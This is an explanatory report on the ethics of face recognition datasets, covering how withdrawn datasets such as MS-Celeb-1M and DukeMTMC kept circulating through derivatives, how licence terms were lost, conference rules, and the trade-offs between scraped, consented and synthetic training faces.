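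Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised for both departures in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper. He added that his team had put up posters at every entrance to the area, describing the research and giving an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. Nobody got in touch. The makers of the celebrity datasets had offered nothing comparable. Still, a student who walked past a poster without reading it had not consented, and the offer could not cover copies that other people downloaded later. Duke told the newspaper it had no way of knowing how those people had used the data.

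Tomasi also wrote that he had never worked on face recognition. That is consistent with the project, since tracking software only has to match pictures of the same pedestrian, and it can use clothes and build to do so. But the paper that introduced the dataset listed security and surveillance among the possible applications, and several Chinese suppliers of police technology, including SenseTime and Hikvision, tested their software on DukeMTMC or on datasets made from it.

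Neither Microsoft nor Duke asked researchers to stop using the data. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) compared six datasets that their makers had wholly or partly withdrawn. Only the makers of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures with many offensive labels, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. The makers of MegaFace wrote that their challenge had met its goals and that maintaining the site would be a burden. Tomasi explained in Duke's student newspaper what had gone wrong, but a researcher abroad looking for the download page was unlikely to see it there.

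Some researchers responded to the withdrawals by looking for other copies of the data. On Reddit, a student writing a thesis on matching pedestrians across cameras asked whether anyone still had DukeMTMC, saying that all the papers on the subject used it. MS-Celeb-1M appeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, in June 2019. According to Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb*, people had downloaded it 44 times by 10 June. That October, Imperial College London and InsightFace ran a competition and offered entrants 25 gigabytes of faces cropped from the dataset. Huawei and another company provided the prize money. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and released a smaller version of the dataset.

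### What researchers used in 2020

The best evidence of what the withdrawals achieved is now several years old. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, listed 54 datasets of faces and people, each with at least 100 citations, and chose three to study. Labeled Faces in the Wild had the most citations per year, and MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were the most cited of those their makers had withdrawn.

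The researchers listed the derivatives of each dataset, meaning anything made from it, including altered copies and trained models. In December 2020 they collected papers that cited a dataset or one of its better-known derivatives, about 1,400 each for the two withdrawn datasets and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled a fifth of the papers for each dataset, up to a maximum of 400, and spread the sample over the years of publication. Peng read the 946 sampled papers and recorded which dataset or derivative, if any, each had used.

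In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, he found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting derivatives:

| What the researchers used in 2020 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A dataset made from it | 17 | 72 |
| A model trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

Since the sample covered a fifth of the papers, the full numbers were probably around 270 and 365. They could be higher, because the team knew of no systematic way to find every derivative and looked only at published research. Some researchers had probably finished their experiments before April 2019, and others may not have heard about the withdrawal, so the figures do not show that hundreds of researchers defied it.

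Most researchers did not need the original datasets. If Microsoft had erased every copy of the original MS-Celeb-1M, that would have directly prevented only about a fifth of these uses. Erasing the original DukeMTMC would have directly prevented only one in 73.

Researchers may not have known that they were using a withdrawn dataset. For 42 of the papers, Peng's team could not work out which version had been used. Seven papers reported training on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M but did not specify which of several it was. Of 60 papers the team checked, six included a link or other directions to the data. A reviewer trying to enforce a withdrawal would often have had trouble telling whether it applied to a paper.

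### Four kinds of derivative

Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets and described four ways a derivative can raise new ethical questions. A single derivative can raise them in more than one way.

The most common reason for making a derived dataset, with 21 examples, is a new application. DukeMTMC-ReID, which accounts for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC in 2020, is a benchmark for re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from other cameras. Its makers cropped pedestrians out of the original video, and the training part has 16,522 crops of 702 people. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, software could make all the crops from the original's annotations, so the new benchmark took far less work than filming and labelling people again. Another team digitally added masks to the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, for research on recognising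 people who have covered their faces, some of whom may have done so partly to avoid recognition.

A model trained on MS-Celeb-1M is another kind of derivative. Developers can use it to benefit from the dataset without handling any of the photographs. They can use the model as it is or adapt it to a task the dataset's makers never considered.

Seven of the derivatives add annotations, such as gender, race or attractiveness. Racial Faces in the Wild, for example, was made with good intentions, as a benchmark for measuring whether recognisers work equally well for different groups. Its makers gave people from MS-Celeb-1M racial labels they had not chosen, sorting them into four groups of 3,000, partly by uploading their pictures to a commercial service run by Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company.

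The remaining derivatives make technical changes to the data without changing its purpose. Five are cleaned copies of MS-Celeb-1M, and five contain faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild that have been cropped, straightened or turned to the front. Even cleaning can remove more pictures of one group than of another. It also makes the data more useful, so researchers can easily end up using a cleaned copy in place of the original.

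### How the licence terms got lost

MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and did not permit anyone to distribute the dataset or its derivatives. But Peng and colleagues found models trained on it released in 21 GitHub repositories. Only three of the repositories repeated the non-commercial restriction.

The paper's summary lists the other 18 under "commercial licenses", but according to its appendix only nine had licences that allow commercial use (seven MIT, one Apache 2.0 and one BSD). The other nine had no licence. Under copyright law, a missing licence normally means that the owner has given no general permission, so a careful company would not read it as a commercial licence. But it also does not reveal Microsoft's restriction, and a less careful company might use the model.

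Derivative datasets kept the restriction more often. The team found it in all four DukeMTMC derivatives it checked, and in four of seven for MS-Celeb-1M. The difference may be due to DukeMTMC's Creative Commons licence, which had a ShareAlike condition requiring people to pass on the same terms. It could also be because Microsoft took its licence offline together with the dataset, so people could only check the terms in an archived copy of the page. The numbers are too small to distinguish between these explanations, but losing access to the licence is an avoidable side effect of withdrawing a dataset by deleting its website.

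To see how developers thought about such restrictions, Peng and colleagues collected 14 online discussions about the commercial use of models trained on non-commercial data, mostly ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled pictures. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumed the data's licence did not apply to the model "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The team calls this evidence anecdotal, but it fits the GitHub counts.

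Labeled Faces in the Wild had no licence, and its makers never withdrew it, but its use also changed. Researchers used archived versions of its website to date the results that developers had submitted. Commercial systems accounted for three of the 38 results added before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The best system's accuracy in judging whether two pictures showed the same person rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by the time of the study. At least four companies used their scores on the dataset in advertising.

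The faces of the people in those news photographs were therefore being used for marketing. In 2019, twelve years after releasing the benchmark, its makers warned against drawing commercial conclusions from it, but the warning has no legal force. Even if the makers had obtained consent in 2007, it might not have covered this later use, as with FERET.

### What makers still distributed in 2025

Since the study by Peng and colleagues, many more face datasets have disappeared from their makers' websites. In 2025 Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked 16 collections of real faces that researchers or companies had used to train recognisers:

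| Status in 2025 | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Makers still distribute it | CelebFaces, IMDb-Face, MS1MV2 |
| Makers no longer distribute it | CASIA-WebFace, VGGFace, VGGFace2, MS-Celeb-1M, MS1M-Glint, UMDFaces, MegaFace2, MillionCelebs, WebFace260M, WebFace42M |
| Never public | Two Facebook collections, one Google collection |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this a "systemic retraction" and attribute it to the ethical, legal and technical problems of scraped data. This goes further than their evidence, because they list which datasets are unavailable but not why. A university may close a page because someone complained, a server failed or a doctoral student graduated. They also note that people often redistribute these datasets online, so "unavailable" means only that the makers no longer supply them.

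MS1MV2, a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, was still available from its makers six years after Microsoft withdrew the original. The cleaning removed roughly four in ten of the images and 15,000 of the people because of errors in the data, not because anyone had asked to be removed. It also made the dataset easier to train on.

Researchers still use copies of withdrawn datasets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared InsightFace recognisers, some of which were trained on such copies. UTILFACE, the 2026 privacy benchmark by Wei and colleagues, draws on four sources totalling about 69.55 million images. One is MS1MV2, which is derived from MS-Celeb-1M, and two others, MegaFace and WebFace42M, were no longer available from their makers in 2025. UTILFACE consists of file names and scripts, so other researchers have a reason to obtain all four collections.

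### Conference rules

Researchers in this field publish mainly at conferences, so the organisers can discourage the use of a dataset even after its makers have lost control of it. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, added advice on withdrawn datasets to its reviewer guidelines in November 2021. The 2026 version names DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M. Under the guidelines, using such a dataset "should invite very close scrutiny" but is not in itself grounds for rejecting a paper. Reviewers should flag the paper and consider whether the authors had a good reason and whether another dataset would have been suitable. They may not demand that authors test on a withdrawn dataset.

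A doctoral student with a new method for matching pedestrians might prefer to avoid DukeMTMC-ReID but fear that reviewers will ask for the usual comparison on it. In *About Datasets*, a help page for authors, Kellenberger recommends leaving the dataset out and explaining that this may affect comparisons with earlier work. Authors may still use it if they have no other way to make a fair comparison and they justify the choice in detail.

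Other conferences have stricter written rules. ECCV 2026, another computer vision conference, tells authors that they should not use DukeMTMC-ReID, though it expects to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional cases. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks authors to check with a dataset's makers that it is still available for use. If the makers have taken it down, authors should use it only "for the purposes of audit or critical assessment".

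These rules depend on what the makers have withdrawn. Nobody has withdrawn MS1MV2, so an author can use it and comply with the letter of every rule, even though every picture in it comes from a dataset that CVPR names. The rules also do not address models trained on withdrawn data, which accounted for almost half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in the 2020 sample. Organisers could extend their lists to cleaned copies, since CVPR already names one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID. Banning models would be harder, because a ban on every recogniser trained on MS-Celeb-1M would affect a great many papers that use one only as a measuring tool, as Wei and colleagues do.

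### Where a removal request stops working

Suppose that one of the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M learns about the dataset and wants her face removed. Her picture may have passed through several hands:

| Stage | What a request for removal can achieve |
|---|---|
| Photograph on a news website | The website can delete it, but existing downloads remain |
| Original dataset, such as MS-Celeb-1M | The maker can leave her out of future downloads, until it withdraws the dataset |
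| Cleaned copy, such as MS1MV2 | The copy's makers can do the same if she asks them separately |
| Trained recogniser | Deleting her pictures has no effect on the finished model |
| Product that uses the recogniser | The seller may not know that her pictures played any part |

Deleting the photograph at its source would not have changed Microsoft's dataset, which contained image files rather than links like VGGFace's. Such deletions are common. *Training vision AI models with public data* (2025) examined five open datasets of pictures and videos from the web and found that many items in each were no longer accessible at their original addresses. Some of the people who removed them may have objected to their use in datasets, but accounts also close for many other reasons.

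A person's request that a dataset's makers delete her images loses most of its effect once someone else has downloaded the dataset. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to inform everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Makers who offered the files on an open website, as Duke's researchers did, have no list of people to inform. Withdrawing the dataset can make her position worse, because the copies remain but the official page, the obvious place to complain, disappears.

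Removing a person from a trained recogniser is technically difficult because no particular group of its parameters corresponds to that person alone. To exclude them reliably, the developer would have to retrain the model without their pictures, and even the new model would probably recognise them almost as well. A removal request can therefore still keep their pictures out of future training, but it changes very little in practice once a model has been trained.

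Someone who wants to leave a dataset has the best chance before its makers release it. The makers could keep a register of downloaders and require them to delete pictures on request, but this would work only while people got the data directly from the makers. Peng and colleagues recommend that makers keep maintaining a dataset after releasing it, state clearly whether its terms apply to models trained on it, and approve unusual derivatives case by case. Dataset makers told them that this would add to work that already earns little recognition.

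### Copies for audit and replication

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, both critics of scraped datasets, make a serious argument against erasing withdrawn datasets completely. They argue that if a dataset has shaped systems people encounter in everyday life, others must be able to study it. They also say that researchers still have to work out how to give access without perpetuating the harm.

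Much of the evidence about MS-Celeb-1M depends on access to the data. Harvey could show that it contained hundreds of journalists because he had the list of names. Dulhanty and Wong needed that list and the pictures in VGGFace2 to test whether ArcFace found people from its training data more easily than other people. VGGFace2's makers no longer distribute it, so repeating the experiment exactly would require an unofficial copy. Erasing every copy would also help a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny of what it had collected.

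Replication is a somewhat weaker reason. Losing a standard benchmark makes methods hard to compare for a few years, but researchers replace benchmarks anyway once scores approach 100%. The need is smaller still for training data, because a team can compare an old method with a new one by training both on another dataset.

Neither purpose requires a public download. Auditors need the names and sources to find out who is in a dataset, and the pictures to find out what a model has memorised, but a few supervised copies would be enough for both. Luccioni and colleagues propose a central repository that would archive datasets, give each a permanent identifier and record which ones their makers have withdrawn and why. The repository could require people to apply for access to the pictures, as FERET does. It would still hold the faces of people who never agreed to be in it, so it would need a way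 for them to find out and have their pictures removed, even if that made exact replication harder.

The known uses after the withdrawals mostly fall outside this argument. The 2019 competition offered the MS-Celeb-1M faces for building better recognisers, and UTILFACE uses MS1MV2 for test faces. Neither was meant to find out what Microsoft had done. Even a clear request from a dataset's makers may not prevent such uses. Luccioni and colleagues found that Tiny Images was still circulating after such a request, and that CIFAR-10, a popular dataset made from it, was still in active use. Nobody seems to have measured whether Tiny Images would have circulated more widely without the request.

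## What a researcher decides by choosing a base dataset

Early in most face recognition projects, researchers choose an existing collection to start from, called the base dataset. Some chose MS-Celeb-1M even after Microsoft had withdrawn it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* sorts the ethical problems of datasets under four headings: how the makers created a dataset, what it contains, how they distribute it and what it is for. Researchers who adopt a finished dataset can choose freely only what to use it for. They can delete pictures or add labels, but they usually can't go back and ask the people in it for their consent.

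### Accuracy across training sets

In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared face recognisers with the same neural network architecture, IResNet50, but trained on different datasets. They averaged each recogniser's accuracy on three benchmarks of real photographs: Labeled Faces in the Wild; CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles; and AgeDB-30, which pairs pictures taken about 30 years apart. In each benchmark, half of the pairs show the same person, so guessing would score about 50%.

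| Training set | Faces | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glint360K | Real | 17 million | 99.14% |
| MS1MV2 | Real | 5.8 million | 98.66% |
| VGGFace2 | Real | 3.3 million | 97.35% |
| VariFace | Synthetic | 6 million | 97.22% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 0.5 million | 96.52% |
| GlintAsian | Real | 2.9 million | 96.06% |
| MorphFace | Synthetic | 1.2 million | 95.80% |

In 1,000 pairs, the recogniser trained on Glint360K makes about 9 mistakes, the one trained on MS1MV2 about 13, and the one trained on CASIA-WebFace about 35. A researcher who gives up Glint360K for CASIA-WebFace therefore accepts about four times as many errors. The differences look small in the scores because all of them are close to 100%.

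Larger datasets did not always score higher. A combination of MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace with 14.7 million images reached 98.24%, less than MS1MV2 reached with far fewer images. GlintAsian has almost six times as many images as CASIA-WebFace and scored slightly lower. If most of its people are Asian, as the name suggests, the lower score may be due more to who is in the benchmarks than to the quality of the dataset. The figures also come from different teams, whose training settings were not all the same.

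### When synthetic faces beat real ones

A synthetic face dataset contains generated or computer-rendered faces meant to show people who do not exist. Makers usually produce a version with about 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people, to match the size of CASIA-WebFace. They report an average over five benchmarks: the three above and two harder variants of Labeled Faces in the Wild, one with larger pose differences (CPLFW) and one with larger age differences (CALFW).

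At this size, CASIA-WebFace averaged 94.70% in the 2025 review. VariFace, the best synthetic dataset, reached 94.11%, but its makers have not released it. DigiFace-1M, which Microsoft rendered from scans of 511 consenting people, reached 83.45%.

The review's summary nevertheless reports that two synthetic datasets, VariFace (95.67%) and VIGFace (94.91%), surpass CASIA-WebFace. Both results used versions with six million images, twelve times as many as CASIA-WebFace, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge is an unfair advantage. MS1MV2, with 5.8 million real images, would be a fairer comparison. On the three benchmarks in the table, the recogniser trained on MS1MV2 made about half as many errors as the one trained on VariFace.

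A team can generate more faces without photographing anyone else, so the comparison need not be between datasets of equal size. This is a good reason to use large synthetic datasets, but the extra images often help only a little. Accuracy with Vec2Face rose from 92.00% with 500,000 images to 93.52% with 20 million.

Two papers from 2026 narrow the gap but don't close it. *SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.72% with 500,000 synthetic images and 94.37% with 1.2 million, against 94.78% for CASIA-WebFace. *IDperturb* (Boutros, Caldeira and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.62% with about 500,000, against 94.63%. The CASIA-WebFace figures differ because small changes in training settings slightly change the results, even with the same network and images.

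On single benchmarks, synthetic data had already outperformed real data of equal size. *SDFR* (Otroshi Shahreza, Ecabert and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition for recognisers trained on synthetic faces. One test used IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of mixed quality, with a threshold that accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. A recogniser trained on real faces from CASIA-WebFace accepted 52.43% of the true matches, and an entry trained on 500,000 synthetic faces accepted 60.85%. The two also differed in their training methods, so the data may not explain the whole gap. A recogniser trained on 5.8 million real images from MS-Celeb-1M accepted 96.23%. Whether synthetic faces outperform real ones therefore depends on the test and, even more, on which real dataset they are compared with.

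### The pull towards CASIA-WebFace

Most generators of synthetic faces learn from real photographs, so their makers have to choose a base dataset too. Boutros and colleagues show how much this choice matters, using two copies of the same generator, one trained on FFHQ, NVIDIA's collection of licensed Flickr portraits, and the other on CASIA-WebFace. The generator produces a face to match a given embedding. Their method rotates the embedding by a random angle for each picture, so the pictures of one invented person vary more.

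A researcher who chooses FFHQ, the licensed collection, over CASIA-WebFace loses almost five points in average score. The best recogniser trained on faces from the FFHQ generator averaged 88.79%, compared with 93.62% for the best one from the CASIA-WebFace generator. The gap was less than one point on Labeled Faces in the Wild and more than nine on CFP-FP, the benchmark with profiles. FFHQ may contain too few side views, but it is also only about a seventh of the size of CASIA-WebFace, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

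Mi and colleagues found an even larger gap with a related method, which scored 84.54% with FFHQ and 93.21% with CASIA-WebFace. When they trained the generator on 5.2 million images from MS-Celeb-1M, it scored 92.25%. Using ten times as many scraped pictures therefore did not help, and CASIA-WebFace, which dates from 2014, remained the most attractive choice.

Researchers also choose a dataset because it is convenient and because others have used it. Boutros and colleagues used two generators that were already public, so they did not have to train either one. They explain that they chose these two so that readers could compare their results with earlier work. Mi and colleagues compare their method with 18 earlier ones in a table that puts the CASIA-WebFace score at the top as the target. Tables like this give other researchers another reason to use the same dataset.

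Long use may also make a dataset seem approved. Mi and colleagues begin by noting that most face datasets were crawled from the web without informed consent. Two pages later, they give CASIA-WebFace as an example of "legally compliant real data". The people in that dataset were not asked for consent either, and the paper does not explain why they consider it compliant.

### Testing without real faces

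A researcher who trains only on synthetic faces still normally tests on real ones, because everybody else's scores come from the same real benchmarks. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, examined whether synthetic benchmarks could take their place. They ran 24 recognisers on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real benchmarks, and checked whether both kinds of test put the recognisers in the same order. For this they used Spearman's rank correlation,

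ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of recognisers and d is the difference between a recogniser's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1. If two tests rank four recognisers alike except for swapping the top two, the sum of d² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

MorphFace and Vec2Face averaged 0.87 against the real benchmarks over four measures of error, which is nearly as close as the real benchmarks are to each other. Two datasets designed for testing did worst, with 0.03 and −0.52. A well-chosen synthetic benchmark can therefore usually show which of two recognisers is better. It is less useful for setting the threshold at a border gate, because absolute scores still differ between synthetic and real faces, according to *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026).

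Synthetic benchmarks also depend on scraped photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note in their 2025 review that Vec2Face relies on a model trained on Glint360K, which includes images from CASIA-WebFace. A researcher who tests a recogniser on Vec2Face shows it no real faces but still benefits from pictures of people whom nobody asked for consent.

### Who is represented

A celebrity dataset represents the people film databases and search engines cover best. Harvey found that MS-Celeb-1M contains mostly American and British actors. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that the makers of VGGFace2 warn on their website that the people in it may not represent "the global human population". CASIA-WebFace groups its pictures by person but does not record race, so researchers have to estimate its racial make-up.

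The consequences are easier to measure. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested recognisers on Racial Faces in the Wild, the benchmark whose makers sorted people from MS-Celeb-1M into four groups:

| Training data | Caucasian | Asian | Indian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 93.05% | 85.07% | 88.20% | 85.57% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, 5.8 million images | 99.33% | 97.73% | 98.23% | 98.32% |
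| Synthetic faces, best entry with up to a million images | 85.98% | 80.98% | 82.45% | 76.85% |

The recogniser trained on CASIA-WebFace was wrong about twice as often for the Asian and African groups as for the Caucasian group. This is consistent with the dataset containing mostly white actors, though the test pairs for some groups may also be harder. With MS-Celeb-1M, the gap between the Caucasian and Asian groups shrank from eight points to less than two, but the relative gap grew, with more than three times as many errors for the Asian group as for the Caucasian group. The MS-Celeb-1M scores may also be inflated, because the training data could include some of the people in the test. Using synthetic faces from a generator trained on FFHQ did not remove the difference between groups.

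The choice of dataset also determines the categories in which a researcher can look for unfairness. Diano and colleagues took the race or colour of Brazilian politicians from official election records, where the candidates had described themselves. One category, *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in the 2022 census, has no direct equivalent in American or European schemes. A researcher who starts from Racial Faces in the Wild cannot find out how well a system works for this group.

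When Diano and colleagues tested a recogniser on their most degraded video frames, it identified white politicians most often, then black and *parda* politicians, and those from the groups officially called yellow and indigenous least often. The politicians declared their own race, and electoral quotas and public funding may have influenced their answers. But self-description lets the people depicted choose their own labels, which is rare in face datasets.

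### CelebA's forty labels

CelebA is the most widely used dataset for research on facial attributes, and anyone who builds on it also adopts its set of attribute labels. The CelebA paper has only one sentence on where the labels came from, crediting "a professional labeling company". It does not describe the instructions the company's staff received or how they settled doubtful cases.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, asked two people to label the same 1,000 images independently. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on three images for eyeglasses, 110 for "chubby", 377 for "attractive" and 512 for high cheekbones. The last figure is about what they would have got by labelling at random.

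The team then checked the labels that come with CelebA by finding 5,068 pairs of duplicates, such as the same photograph from two websites, and counting how often the labels differed within a pair. The "attractive" label differed in 482 pairs, or just under 10%, so the company's staff were much more consistent with themselves than the two annotators were with each other. One explanation is that the label records the fairly stable taste of a few people, which others do not share.

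Even labels that sound factual are often wrong. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "bald" and disagreed with 43% of the labels, perhaps because nobody had defined how little hair counts as bald. A model trained on these labels will also learn their inconsistencies.

In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) studied which faces received the label "attractive". They grouped the other 39 attributes by how often they occur together and assigned each image to the group that fitted it best. In the group that combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling, 75% of the women and 28% of the men have the label. In another, which combines facial hair, grey hair, a heavier build and neckties, 6% of the women and 10% of the men have it. Women receive the label more often overall, but their share falls much more than men's when they look older or less conventionally feminine.

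The figure for women in the older group is imprecise because CelebA contains few women in that group. The study also doesn't show that the company's staff would have judged the same face differently if they had thought it belonged to a man. Park and He trained a program on these judgements to predict the label from the other attributes, and it was right for 79% of the test images. A high score on this task means that the program imitates the taste of some unknown people well.

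A researcher can avoid much of this by using only labels that people agree on, such as eyeglasses. But nobody asked the celebrities about using their photographs or publicly rating their looks.

### What dataset makers value

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton argue in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) that such problems follow from the priorities of computer vision as a field. In their account, researchers who make datasets put efficiency above care, universality above context, and work on models above work on data.

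CelebA fits this description well. Its makers bought about eight million labels and explained them in one sentence. They also applied the same forty attributes to every face, which assumes that "big nose" means the same thing everywhere. The description fits some other datasets less well. The Microsoft team spent hundreds of hours checking the pictures in their benchmark, and Diano and colleagues had annotators review every video frame. However, the Microsoft team was checking that the names were right, and did not ask the people named for their consent.

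In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) describe benchmark datasets as infrastructure that researchers rely on without thinking much about who built it. They propose studying the history of each dataset, including who made it, under what conditions, and whose values guided the choice of data. Other researchers could then contest those choices instead of taking the dataset for granted.

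The best argument for using an established dataset is that other people can find its errors. A company's private dataset may contain just as many, but outsiders cannot find or fix them. Wu and colleagues could examine CelebA because any researcher can get it. They corrected one attribute, "mouth slightly open", for which about 21% of the negative labels in their sample were wrong. They checked 60,858 images by hand, trained several classifiers on them, and used disagreements between the classifiers to find doubtful labels among the remaining images. They published the corrected labels, and a model trained on them was more accurate than any reported before.

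*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* also points to useful work that needs public pictures of people, such as software that describes images to blind users or measures who appears in the media.

A common dataset of people who had consented would offer these benefits too, but researchers would have to move to it together. A student who switches alone can no longer compare her results with earlier ones, while the switch mainly benefits strangers. Conference organisers and well-known laboratories are in a better position to go first.

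### When the terms of use favour scraped pictures

The choice of a base dataset also determines what researchers may do with the pictures, and this can be a reason not to choose the dataset with the better claim to consent. In *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested whether face detection programs fail more often for some groups when the picture is poor. They made 75 degraded versions of each of 45,218 images, for instance by adding noise or pixelating them, and counted how often the programs still found the face.

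An earlier study of commercial systems used four datasets. In one, Casual Conversations, actors stated their own age and gender. Dooley and colleagues left it out because its licence restricts changes to the images and, read strictly, might have forbidden adding noise. They kept the other three, Adience, MIAP and UTKFace, in which other people or software estimated age and gender from appearance. Adience consists of pictures collected online.

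A ban on altering the images may well protect the actors, who could reasonably object to appearing in manipulated videos. But here the researchers lost the most reliable labels and relied entirely on datasets whose subjects had not supplied their own labels. The makers of a consented dataset could avoid this by asking participants in advance about harmless changes, such as blurring, and writing the answers into the licence.

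### A competition rule based on labels

The SDFR competition organisers had to decide which base datasets were acceptable. They wanted entrants to train recognisers on synthetic faces because the large real datasets were collected without consent. Entrants could generate the faces with a model trained on real photographs, as long as the photographs had no identity labels or the entrants did not use the labels.

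Generators trained on FFHQ qualified, since FFHQ does not group its pictures by person. DCFace, a synthetic dataset, did not qualify because its generator was trained on pairs of pictures of the same person from CASIA-WebFace. The rule did not ban CASIA-WebFace itself, and a team from Madrid and Cagliari trained a generator on its pictures without using the labels, then produced 400,000 new faces for its entry. The team preferred CASIA-WebFace to FFHQ because its pictures were closer in quality to those in the benchmarks. The entry came last of five in the main task, possibly because the generated faces varied only in pose.

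The reasoning behind the rule is sensible. A generator trained on pictures grouped by person can learn what a particular person looks like, while one trained on unsorted faces is more likely to learn about faces in general. The rule also excluded a dataset that a team from Bologna had made with Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on captioned web images. The team had prompted it with the names of about 18,000 famous people, so the pictures were synthetic but were meant to show real people.

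The rule fails as a test of consent because an actor in CASIA-WebFace has agreed to nothing, whether or not the team that uses his picture also uses his identity label. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues explain in a footnote that they relaxed the rule because so few unlabelled datasets exist, and that outside the competition nobody should train generators on large web-crawled datasets, even without labels. They also let entrants use existing face recognisers to control the generation, but admit that a fully responsible dataset would have to avoid any recogniser trained on scraped faces.

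Even this lenient rule came with lower accuracy. A Brazilian team trained the same network once on permitted synthetic faces and once on DCFace. It averaged 87.1% on the five usual benchmarks with the permitted faces and 92.0% with DCFace, though the team also used twice as many images from DCFace.

### One project and four base datasets

Suppose that a doctoral student has an idea for training recognisers to match profiles with frontal views. She wants to compare her method with the standard one and post the trained models online. She needs several pictures of each person, including side views, and is considering four base datasets:

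| Base dataset | Whose faces, and what they agreed to | Grouped by person | Average on five benchmarks | Problem with posting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 people listed on IMDb; nobody asked them | Yes | 94.7% | Its makers no longer distribute it |
| MS1MV2 | About 85,000 people found on the web; nobody asked them | Yes | 96.4% | Microsoft's terms did not allow sharing derivatives |
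| FFHQ | People in Flickr photos; only the photographers chose a licence | No, so she needs a generator | 88.8% | NVIDIA says not to use it for face recognition |
| DigiFace-1M | Invented people, based on scans of 511 people who agreed | Yes | 83.5% | She has to follow its licence |

The MS1MV2 figure is the average of the scores that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report for a version of MS-Celeb-1M with the same number of images. The four figures come from different studies, so only large differences between them mean much.

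A researcher comparing two training methods needs two recognisers that differ only in the method, and she can train both on any dataset with suitable pictures. She doesn't need the most accurate recogniser, which MS1MV2 would give her. CASIA-WebFace would make it easiest to compare her results with published ones, but she would have to use an unofficial copy. With FFHQ, she would first have to generate faces, probably with the help of a recogniser trained on scraped pictures.

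DigiFace-1M is therefore the best choice for this project. Its faces look artificial, though, so a method that helps with rendered profiles may not help with photographed ones. The low accuracy also depends on how carefully she trains. A recogniser that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues trained on 1.2 million DigiFace-1M images averaged only about 76%, well below what the dataset's makers had achieved with fewer. The winners of the competition's unrestricted task combined DigiFace-1M with faces from a generator trained on FFHQ, used a larger network and reached about 90%.

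She still has to choose a test. If she uses CFP-FP, she can show that her method works on photographs of real people, but those people are again celebrities. If she uses Vec2Face, she can probably show which of her two recognisers is better, but not how often either would fail in practice. The most defensible plan is to develop the method on synthetic faces and run CFP-FP once, at the end.

A company that wants to sell a face-recognition door lock would have to decide differently. A recogniser that gets one pair of faces in six wrong is too inaccurate for a door lock, and none of the other three datasets has the consent of the people in it.

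## What synthetic face datasets take from real photographs

DigiFace-1M was built from face scans of 511 people who had agreed to this use, which is rare among synthetic datasets. Most others come from generators trained on photographs of people who were not asked, so they still raise a question of consent even though the faces they contain don't belong to real people.

### How a synthetic face dataset is made

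Most makers of synthetic face datasets begin by training a generator or downloading one. Older datasets usually come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. One generates faces, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Newer datasets mostly come from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to real photographs. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new face remains.

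Without extra input, a generator produces a different person each time. Training a face recogniser requires several pictures of each person, so the dataset's maker has to choose an identity and condition the generator on it, using an extra input that keeps the person the same. This input is often an embedding. For example, *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) computed the embeddings of real faces in WebFace42M, measured how they vary, and drew new embeddings at random from the same pattern of variation. It kept only those whose cosine similarity to one another was below 0.3, so that no two invented people would look alike.

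The maker then uses the generator to produce many images of each invented person, often 50, with different poses, lighting and expressions. The images must vary enough to train a recogniser well, but not so much that they stop looking like the same person. In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the images of each person in the HyperFace dataset were all very similar, while many images in GANDiffFace that were meant to show the same person did not seem to. Finally, filtering software discards deformed faces, near-duplicates and, in some projects, faces that look too much like someone in the training data.

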